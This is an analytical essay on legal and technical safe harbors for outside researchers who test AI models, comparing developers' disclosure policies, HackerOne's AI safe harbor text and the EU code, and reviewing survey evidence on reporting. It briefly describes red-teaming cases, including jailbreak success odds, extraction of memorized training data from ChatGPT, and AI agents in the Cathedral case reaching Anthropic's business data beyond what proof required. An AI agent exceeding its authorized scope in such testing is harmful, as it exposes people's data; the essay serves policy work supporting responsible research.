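| Cohere | Partial: stress tests allowed on conditions | No | No | No |
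| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

No developer fully protected research on a model's behavior. At Anthropic, a researcher who found a way into customers' accounts had more protection than one who showed that the model produced hate speech. Cohere had no formal safe harbor, but it let people attack its model if they reported any harmful output immediately and used that output only to document the test.

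In January 2024, after reading an early draft of the review, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities OpenAI meant. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, repeated that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the same review, so it doesn't show whether the other developers had since changed their terms.

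### "Final and sole discretion"

In 2024 both Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, and therefore over whether their own promises applied. This weakens the promises when researchers most need them, which is when a report embarrasses the developer. A developer has little reason to sue over a report it welcomes.

Longpre and colleagues call the removal of this clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. In their version, protection depends on whether the researcher followed published rules, which the researcher could prove in court. A developer might reply that no list can name every kind of bad faith, and that someone could steal data while technically following the rules. This supports a flexible definition, but a judge or an outside panel could apply one too.

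Anthropic still includes the clause that Longpre and colleagues quoted in its disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, and also used it in its public bounty program in June 2026. The 2025 policy softens the clause, because Anthropic generally presumes good faith in people who follow a list of rules, and later policy changes don't affect vulnerabilities they have already disclosed.

The larger gap concerns research on the model itself, which Anthropic's disclosure policy and bounty both exclude. The company invites reports of this research by email, but its safe harbor covers research done in accordance with the policy, so someone who emails a report cannot be sure they are protected. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence that extends the safe harbor to reports sent by email.

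### What the two promises would contain

Longpre and colleagues drafted a legal promise in which the developer agrees not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy. The developer also gives up copyright claims over circumvented safeguards, treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any terms of use that would forbid it. In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users, and keep vulnerabilities confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The 90-day period comes from software and would be too long for most behavioral flaws.

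The technical promise is weaker. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would restore any it wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the findings might hurt the company. A firmer promise would be hard to make because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's.

One solution is to let outsiders approve the accounts. A university, government body or nonprofit would choose the researchers, and the developer would give that organization traceable access keys. The organization would be responsible for any misuse of them. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US program through which companies already shared computing resources with researchers. They also cited the University of Michigan, which had acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's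 social media data.

This would stop a developer from rejecting a project because it feared the results. But the developer could still choose only a few friendly partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. A university held responsible for misuse might also turn down risky projects that a developer would have accepted.

The other solution is to give suspended researchers a fair appeal. The developer would publish its criteria, reply within a fixed time and give reasons, ideally with independent reviewers. Researchers would register their projects in advance, listing their institution, account key, dates, and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the developer's filters flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration, then check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, the prompts fit the stated plan, and the researcher had followed the disclosure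 rules.

Requiring researchers to register before testing keeps the staff's work manageable. Suppose filters flag 10,000 accounts in a month and 20 of them belong to researchers. If users could claim to be researchers after being flagged, the owners of the other 9,980 accounts would have a strong incentive to do so. With advance registration, staff need to examine only the 20 researchers and any attackers who also registered.

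But the check on institutions would shut out some legitimate researchers. Reid Southen, an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended, helped write the proposal and is listed on it without an institution. A developer could instead accept a reference or a record of earlier reports from people like him.

### Programs for approved researchers

Developers have often preferred to choose researchers themselves. OpenAI runs a network of outside testers whom it vets and commissions, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members may work as few as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI program that covers subjects such as safety and misuse.

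These programs can offer benefits that a safe harbor does not, such as free credits and deeper access to a model. But Longpre and colleagues reported that applicants without contacts at a company might never get a reply, and described a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff helped. Their evidence came from informal conversations among researchers who had chosen to do this work, so it can't show how often developers turned good applicants away.

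An access program also suits planned research better than chance discoveries. A psychologist who notices a chatbot encouraging a patient's delusion needs protection while running the next few hundred test conversations, before an application could be approved. A safe harbor can cover the psychologist because it sets conditions for the research without selecting who may do it.

### HackerOne's promise, clause by clause

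HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. The company already offered a similar text, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, for ordinary security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares in the first clause that good-faith AI research is authorized. The definition of such research covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it would include the psychologist's conversations. Research on the biased hiring model fits less well, because the researcher must use the findings mainly to promote the security or safety of the AI system or "those who use" it, and the user of a hiring model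 is the employer, not the rejected applicants. Adding "or those affected by it" would cover the applicants.

The company also promises not to sue researchers or report them for the research, even if they bypassed technical protections, which addresses the worry about section 1201 of US copyright law. Researchers lose the benefit of this promise if they act in bad faith, for example by withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data unnecessarily, or copying the model to build a competing product. The promise covers only research reported to the company while its program is active, so someone who publishes without telling the company cannot rely on it.

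A further clause in HackerOne's text exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it. This removes the developer's best legal claim against, for example, a researcher who sent 3,000 prompts about self-harm. The text provides a legal safe harbor but at most implies a technical one, because it does not mention accounts. A researcher could argue that a developer shouldn't close an account over conduct it has exempted, but an automatic filter may close it anyway, and the text does not offer an appeal or require the developer to restore the account.

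If someone else sues the researcher, the company will state on request that the researcher acted in good faith. That could help in court, but the company does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

Finally, the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. This is unavoidable, since no company can waive another's right to sue, but it leaves a large gap where several companies supply one product. If the maker of an email assistant adopts the text and the developer of the underlying model doesn't, a tester has protection from only one of them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty leaves the same gap by requiring people who test connections between its models and outside tools to obey the terms of any third parties. GitHub, which hosts software projects, narrows the gap in its own bounty by passing details of a report to an affected company only after telling the researcher and getting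 that company's commitment not to sue.

### Adoption and the power to judge

In its launch announcement, HackerOne named several well-known customers, including Anthropic, but did not identify any company that had adopted the new text. Adopters display a badge on their program pages, so researchers have to check each program. According to HackerOne's guidance, new programs get the Gold Standard automatically, but a company has to choose the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. HackerOne could probably increase adoption by making the AI version automatic for any program that covers an AI product.

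HackerOne's guidance also says that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, they should look to accepted best practices. The guidance adds that a company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. These rules are sensible, but they are missing from the short statement that companies adopt, and HackerOne names no one to settle a dispute.

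In a dispute over Anthropic's older disclosure program, a researcher could have cited HackerOne's guidance while Anthropic relied on its own policy. When Anthropic closed the program to new reports in May 2026, HackerOne's records listed it as protected by the Gold Standard but left the entry for the AI version blank. Anthropic's policy let the company alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

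### Duties for evaluators and developers

A developer may be more willing to promise not to punish testers if it knows how they will behave. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce wrote its own policy to meet this requirement. Under that policy, Transluce may refuse to give advance notice to developers without a safe harbor, so a developer that wants early warning has a reason to offer one.

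OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and Meta declined. The relevant part covers the most advanced models and "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed. They also agree to publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators.

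Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The code therefore offers both kinds of safe harbor and, unlike HackerOne's text, limits how long findings can be kept secret. However, it protects a much narrower group of people. It would not protect the psychologist unless a developer had accepted them as an evaluator, and a chatbot's effect on a few ill users might not count as a systemic risk.

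### When a test exposes someone else's data

Suppose a researcher tests an email assistant on their own mailbox, but a fault makes it forward a stranger's messages. The rules that Longpre and colleagues propose would require the researcher to stop, report the problem immediately and delete all copies. Anthropic's policy likewise forbids researchers to keep any data and tells them to report accidental access.

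These rules protect the stranger but leave less evidence. A developer could claim that the leak exposed one message when it had exposed 50. The researcher can reduce this risk by recording the time, the number of messages and the type of data without keeping their contents, and by asking the developer to preserve its own logs. A researcher who keeps testing to find out how many mailboxes are open has a much weaker claim to protection, even if finding more of them would make a better report.

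A third party who has made no such promise may still complain or sue. IBM declares that good-faith research under its policy "shall not be considered a data breach", but a regulator does not have to accept that description. HackerOne is more cautious, telling companies only that an authorization statement may help them distinguish research from a breach under some privacy laws.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

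In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software. Cathedral ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty and reached meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting.

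Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the agents had reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, model code or weights. It also said Cathedral had turned to the outside tools only after failing for days to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

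Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty's terms, failing to disclose everything it had done, and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Each company had something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic had suffered an embarrassing intrusion.

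Anthropic's disclosure policy supports part of its complaint. The policy excludes systems that a service provider owns or runs, even under an Anthropic web address, and allows researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it. If the bounty had the same terms in October, the route through outside software was probably out of scope. Without a full log, it is harder to judge whether Cathedral took too much data. One screen showing that the personnel system was open would have been enough proof, so reading many conversations would have been unnecessary.

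Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He concluded that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His review supports the importance of the finding but does not establish whether Cathedral followed the rules. A developer should fix a serious flaw even if the researcher who found it broke the rules.

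HackerOne's AI safe harbor would not have resolved the dispute. It protects tests of AI systems, but Cathedral used AI to test business software, which the Gold Standard covers. Anthropic also could not have waived the software suppliers' right to sue. Clearer rules for agents would help more. An agent can open hundreds of files before anyone looks at its work, so a developer could require testers to set a file limit in advance, keep a complete log, and have a person approve each step past the first proof of access. With such a log, an independent reviewer could have checked both companies' claims.

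### Attackers who claim to be researchers

The main objection to safe harbors is that they would protect people who misuse models. A person who wants help with a weapon could claim to be testing a chatbot's safeguards, and could report one jailbreak while continuing to use another.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reply that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules, and that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws whether or not researchers do. The reply works well for the legal promise, because the developer can wait for the evidence before deciding whether to sue, and someone who used the answers to hurt people would have broken the conditions. The promise also doesn't stop the police from acting.

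It works less well for the technical promise, because an attacker can do the harm before anyone reviews the account. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker whose account the developer closes after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through. An attacker who makes 300 attempts from a protected account has about a 95% chance. Klyman and colleagues' claim that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" is therefore too strong. Longpre and colleagues are more careful in their longer paper and call for more evidence on the trade-off.

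Developers can limit this risk by varying the protection with the type of test. An attacker gains almost nothing from an account protected for tests of sycophancy or bias, so a developer could offer one to anyone who registers a plan. For tests involving biological weapons, it could require outside approval of each researcher and monitor the account closely. In both cases it could leave its filters on, because researchers checking whether the safeguards work need to test them under the same conditions as ordinary users.

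Voluntary promises may not spread far. By June 2024, several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until a government compelled them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that both developers and lawmakers create targeted safe harbors for testers who follow established best practices. It also warns against leaving a "liability gap". For example, if a law blocked every claim against researchers, patients whose records were exposed by a careless tester would have no one to sue. Lawmakers could avoid this by barring only the developer's claims, which are the only claims a voluntary promise waives.

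## Whether hostility or openness changes what gets reported

Safe harbors are useful only if researchers would otherwise hold something back, and some people doubt that they would. When US officials considered exempting security research from part of copyright law, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that supporters had offered very little evidence that researchers were declining to test products. In response to that objection, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues tried to measure researchers' fear of legal action in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017).

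### How developers treat researchers

A hostile developer sues or threatens to sue researchers, closes their accounts, ignores their reports or denies real flaws. An open developer has a clear reporting channel, replies to reports, gives credit and fixes what it can. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from several countries published guidance that makes parts of openness easy to check. Under that guidance, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, software makers should authorize good-faith research in writing, acknowledge reports within two to three business days, and drop confidentiality terms that would stop a researcher from ever publishing.

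A developer can be open to one kind of research and hostile to another. It may answer a report of a leaking database within a day but close the account of someone testing for hate speech. When a developer doesn't reply, the researcher can't tell whether the staff are hostile, overworked or no longer reading that mailbox, and may give up whatever the reason.

Hostility from developers could change whether researchers test, what they test, whom they tell, and whether they warn the developer before publishing. A psychologist who hears that a developer closes researchers' accounts might abandon a study of its chatbot, or run the study on an open-weight model, which nobody can take away. The psychologist might also finish the study but show it only to colleagues, or publish it without warning the developer. In each case, the developer receives no report, which is also what would happen if its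 chatbot had no flaws.

### What software researchers say they do

In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to study disclosure. One working group ran an online survey that 414 researchers answered. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) reports that 92% usually coordinated with the vendor or a third party, 4% usually went straight to the public, and 4% usually told nobody.

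Three in five respondents gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. More than a quarter had published a vulnerability because the vendor missed a deadline for responding, and another 20% had considered it. Nearly all (95%) expected to be told when the vendor had fixed the bug, but only 58% were told. Regular updates were a more common expectation (70%) than payment (15%).

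These answers suggest that silence pushes some researchers to publish early. They are less useful for estimating how many people never report, because the working group recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts, which it acknowledged favored people who already knew about disclosure. Someone who finds a bug and tells nobody also has little reason to fill in a survey about reporting, so the true share is probably higher than 4%.

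Gamero-Garrido and colleagues sent survey invitations to 1,369 people who had posted on vulnerability mailing lists, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed the survey. Of these, 22% had received legal threats over their research, and two people had been defendants in court. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target.

The survey asked about four other obstacles in the same way, including lack of time and lack of data, to avoid leading people toward citing legal concerns. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree about legal concerns as about the other obstacles. Half of those who had received a threat strongly agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target, while 29% strongly disagreed.

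Their comments describe what happened to some findings after a threat or a scare. One person "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed the notes. Others published anonymously or passed the data to a journalist, so the public got the information but the vendor had no known contact to ask for details.

For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Both are journalists, and one writes under the pseudonym Dissent Doe. About half of each group had received a legal threat. Doe and Whittaker also give a figure of 69%, which is consistent with this if it is a share of the 86 people who had faced any kind of threat. The rate for researchers is more than twice the one Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that threats have become more common, because Doe and Whittaker advertised their survey as one about threats.

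Most people who received a legal threat (63%) did not retract or change their work. Among researchers threatened by criminals, 85% changed nothing. Legal threats may work better because they also reach the employer. Some respondents said their employer had decided to retract to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. Threats can also deter people who never receive one. Across the whole sample, 44% said fear of threats had affected their work.

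### Silence and lawsuits compared

Bug bounty hunters see unresponsive programs as a bigger problem than legal threats. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Among 16 challenges, poor responsiveness ranked first, dissatisfaction with the program's response second, and legal threats fifteenth.

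The ranking comes from a statistical model that gives each factor a worth. The chance that a hunter rates one factor above another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of the two. Poor responsiveness had a worth of 0.130 and legal threats 0.028, so a hunter who ranks one above the other has a predicted 82% chance of putting poor responsiveness first.

Bounty hunters worry less about lawsuits than NTIA's respondents, 60% of whom worried about legal action, because they mostly work for companies that have invited them to test. They avoid companies where lawsuits are likely, and those companies lose their reports. Many choose a company partly for its legal promises. Legal safe harbor ranked fifth of 15 factors in choosing a program, and six of the people interviewed would not consider a program without one.

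Disputes can discourage reports even inside a bounty program. Two interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that they might not report a possible bug, to avoid an argument over whether it was in scope. Another said that exploiting bugs became more attractive after frustrating dealings with a program.

Researchers sometimes don't report what they find because the company has no channel for reports. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 hackers, described in Dissent's *25 per cent of hackers don't report bugs* (2018), one in four had left a vulnerability unreported for this reason. HackerOne sells such channels, so it had an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible. A company can also remove this obstacle more cheaply than any other.

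### Who gets permission to test

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to admit. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software asking permission to test a product. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20, after the team excluded companies that might never have seen the request, broke off contact or insisted on a phone call.

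The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers' status may not explain all of it. Of the 33 companies the academics wrote to, 15 already had a disclosure policy, compared with three of the 20 the independent researchers wrote to. Companies with policies were somewhat more likely to grant permission, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only four people made the requests, so their personal reputations could also have mattered.

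Of the 15 companies that gave permission, four wanted editorial control over the published findings and two required a nondisclosure agreement. Three researchers who had first agreed to take part in the experiment withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies, the same fear the experiment was meant to study.

### Counting reports after a program opens

If openness brings in reports, an organization should receive more of them after it widens its policy. In January 2021, the US Department of Defense extended its disclosure program from its public websites to all its publicly accessible systems. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Annual Report* for 2021 gives totals for that year and since the launch in November 2016, which are enough to calculate rough averages for the earlier period.

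| | November 2016 to December 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports per month | about 520 | 979 |
| Actionable reports per month | about 330 | 465 |
| Share of reports that were actionable | 65% | 48% |

The number of reports nearly doubled, but the number the department could act on rose by only about 40%. The wider scope may not have caused most of either increase. Only 525 reports in 2021 fell into the newly opened categories, or about 44 a month, which is less than a tenth of the rise. Some newly eligible systems may have been counted as websites, so that count could understate the effect of the wider scope. But the program may already have been growing quickly before 2021, and the annual report gives no separate total for 2020.

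Other programs offer even less data for comparison. *CISA: Public researchers tipped feds* (SC Media) reports that a shared platform for US civilian agencies had received 4,091 submissions, 1,330 of them valid, from 40 agency programs by the end of 2022. Nobody knows how many of those researchers would have reached the agencies another way. Belgium's legal protection for ethical hackers took effect on February 15, 2023, according to News.belgium (2024). The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Annual Report 2023* lists 98 coordinated disclosures that year but gives no figure for 2022, so readers cannot tell from it whether the law made a difference.

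An Atlantic Council study compared reports of vulnerabilities in commercial and open-source software before and after China introduced new disclosure regulations, which might have been expected to reduce reports from Chinese researchers. The regulations had an effect in some circumstances, but it was smaller and less consistent than the Atlantic Council team had expected. Researchers may adapt to a bad rule better than its critics fear. However, because the study used a simple comparison over time, other events in the same months could have hidden a larger effect or produced a false one.

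### Fear and ignorance among AI researchers

The evidence on AI is thinner. In their 2024 proposal for safe harbors, Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and others who test AI models. They describe effects on three of the four decisions. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a kind of test. Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images would reveal more. Others share sensitive findings only with close contacts.

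The choice of model may also reflect this caution. Longpre and colleagues noticed that much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test without risking an account. That doesn't prove researchers were avoiding hostile companies, since a downloaded model is also cheaper to run and easier to examine. But if researchers favor models that are less risky to test, flaws in the chatbots most people use may get less attention.

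These observations are good evidence that such caution exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because the sample left out people who had been too worried to start. Longpre and colleagues add that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so the risk to researchers may have been smaller than they feared.

Researchers who don't know where to report a problem can be mistaken for researchers who fear retaliation, because both may stay silent. The FLARE-AI team found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. A developer could fix this by advertising its form, but that will not help if researchers already know about the form and expect to lose their accounts for using it. The finding came from discussions and the team gave no percentage, so nobody can say which problem is larger.

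### Suspensions and a hacking claim

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. This is understandable, but it means readers can't check whether the researchers had followed the rules or find out how the companies would respond.

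Midjourney suspended accounts most often, and it had a public dispute with the artist Reid Southen. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen during this work without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. It also blocked his credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for him to open new accounts.

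Midjourney's side of the dispute has to come from its terms of service, which warned that if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." A company has a legitimate interest in stopping users from copying film stills, but the terms made no exception for people investigating whether the generator copies them, who have to produce some copies to find out.

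OpenAI made a more serious accusation against the New York Times, which had sued it for copyright infringement. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Unlike a researcher who reports a flaw so that the developer can fix it, the Times was gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Still, an academic who ran similar tests would have reason to worry. Meta took a similar position in advance through its Llama 2 license, which ends a user's right to the model if its outputs are used in intellectual property litigation.

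All these examples date from early 2024 or before, and all but the anonymous suspensions concern copyright, where a researcher's findings could cost the developer money in court. They don't establish how developers treat someone who reports sycophancy or bias. The best-documented dispute of 2026, between Cathedral and Anthropic, is little evidence of this either, because it was about an intrusion into business software.

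### Prompt replies and unanswered ones

Some developers have ignored reports without threatening anyone. Piao and colleagues describe how Nicholas Boucher and other researchers found that a single invisible character could disrupt several companies' commercial language models. The researchers received little response when they reported the problem, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time. The companies may have doubted its importance, but the researchers had no way of knowing.

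OpenAI responded better to outsiders in other cases. It dealt with Zenity Labs' rogue-agent attack before publication and widened its safe harbor after criticism. But like any company, it had commercial reasons to fix a security hole.

The 2023 disclosure of a privacy flaw in ChatGPT shows the stages more clearly. That July, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that they could get ChatGPT to reproduce memorized training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

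The fix is harder to date. After publication, the technology site Engadget could still reproduce some of the results. Within a week, according to 404 Media, ChatGPT was refusing the request and warning that it might violate OpenAI's terms. Blocking the request stopped one way of extracting the memorized text but did not remove it from the model. Other researchers may also have taken the warning to mean that repeating the test to check the fix could put their accounts at risk.

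The researchers gave OpenAI the details and time to act before publishing, so notice and publication worked as they would for a software bug. The disclosure is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat an unknown reporter, because the team included prominent security researchers at one of its largest competitors.

### Why a long list of reports can be a good sign

Suppose outsiders find 50 flaws in an open developer's model and report 40 of them, but find 100 in a hostile developer's model and report only 20. A journalist who compared the number of reports would probably criticize the open developer, even though outsiders found half as many flaws in its model.

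Comparing developers also mixes up cause and effect. A company may open a program because it already has enough staff to handle reports, and those staff would have answered researchers faster even without the program. Another may turn hostile because of a series of embarrassing reports. A company with a popular chatbot will attract more testers whatever its policy.

Well-known researchers may get faster replies because their reports are better, because the staff know them, or because ignoring them would bring bad publicity. If these researchers also prefer open developers, those developers will appear to receive better reports even if their openness has no effect on anyone else.

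Several independent surveys of software researchers have found that some avoid targets or withhold findings because they fear the law, so legal risk very likely does deter some research and reporting. The size of this effect is much less certain. It would be a mistake to apply the 38% figure from software to people who test chatbots, because they face a smaller risk of a lawsuit under US anti-hacking law but a greater risk of losing the account they need for their work.

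### Withholding notice from developers that retaliate

Researchers can penalize hostility by withholding advance notice, as Transluce may do when a developer has shown "a pattern of retaliating against security researchers or evaluators". The developer would then learn about its flaws at the same time as everyone else. In principle, researchers can enforce this norm without a court or regulator.

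Whether the threat to withhold advance notice works depends on how many researchers make it. Suppose a month's notice of a serious flaw saves a developer $100,000, and outsiders send it 50 such reports a year. If Transluce sends two of them and withholds notice, the developer loses $200,000. If the researchers behind half of all reports did the same, the cost would be $2.5 million. A developer might accept a $200,000 loss to suppress one damaging study, but it would have more reason to hesitate at $2.5 million.

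Many researchers can't risk joining in. A graduate student who relies on a developer's model for other work has more to lose from a quarrel than Transluce does. A researcher who publishes without notice may also lose the protection of a safe harbor such as HackerOne's. That loss matters a good deal when the developer has a safe harbor but honors it selectively.

The larger problem is that withholding notice to punish a developer may harm users. If Transluce published a working universal jailbreak without notice, and did not use its exception for dangerous information, the developer would suffer some embarrassment, while other people would face the risk of misuse. The threat to withhold notice adds little for behavioral flaws such as sycophancy, where Transluce promises no notice anyway, so it has the most force in the cases where carrying it out is most dangerous.

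A milder sanction would avoid some of this. A researcher could cut the notice from 60 days to seven, or send the report through CERT/CC so that the developer gets the facts without learning who found them. Evaluators could also agree on what counts as a pattern of retaliation. As written, Transluce alone decides, which resembles the "sole discretion" that researchers object to in developers' policies. Publishing the evidence and letting the developer answer it would make the sanction fairer and give other researchers more reason to adopt it.

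### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would use differences in when developers change their policies. Piao and colleagues have already identified 205 changes in archived policies from 48 AI companies. If those companies released monthly counts of valid reports, researchers could compare each company's counts before and after a change with those of companies that had not yet made that change.

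For example, suppose a developer adopts a safe harbor and the number of valid reports it receives rises from 20 to 35 a month. If the number rose from 20 to 28 at similar developers without a safe harbor over the same period, perhaps because AI tools had made flaws easier to find, the best estimate of the safe harbor's effect would be seven extra reports a month, not 15.

Data from a single developer would rarely be enough to show whether hostility or openness changes reporting. If a developer receives ten valid reports in an average month, chance alone will often move the count by three or more. A 20% increase over a year would raise its total from 120 to 144, which could easily be luck. Across ten such developers, the same increase would raise the total from 1,200 to 1,440, which would be very hard to explain by chance.

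The comparison would be more convincing if the developers who went first were also chosen at random. Companies may resist this, but the Pentagon has run a similar program. In April 2021 it began a pilot that let outsiders test the systems of 14 defense contractors, and it added more companies every 60 days. In the first nine months, the DoD Cyber Crime Center counted 944 reports from 247 researchers, and 39% of the reports were actionable. The contractors had volunteered, and their order does not seem to have been random, but a similar pilot for AI developers could randomize the order at little extra cost.

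Counts of reports would still miss the flaws that researchers keep to themselves. The study could recruit a panel of researchers and ask them to record each flaw in a confidential register before deciding what to do with it. The register would need only the date, the developer, the type of flaw and a hash of the full description, so that anyone who stole it could not learn how to exploit the flaws. The organizers could then see what share of the flaws researchers reported to the developer, shared only with colleagues or made public without notifying the developer. They should also recruit people who have stopped testing, since a panel of active reporters would have the same weakness as the earlier surveys.

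The same panel could help show whether researchers stay silent because they fear retaliation or because they don't know how to report, and it wouldn't need any developer's cooperation. The organizers would randomly divide 300 researchers into three groups. The first would receive no extra information, the second a guide to the developers' reporting channels, and the third the same guide with a plain summary of each developer's promises not to retaliate. More reporting in the second group than in the first would show that not knowing how to report was part of the problem, and a further increase in the third would show that fear was too.

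Even this design could fail if too few participants found flaws. If only a third of the panel found one during the study, each group would have about 33 people with something to report, and a rise in reporting from 40% to 60% could easily be due to chance. The organizers could solve this by giving everyone the same known flaw to rediscover. But they would then be measuring how people treat a flaw they were given, and would learn nothing about researchers who are too worried to start looking.
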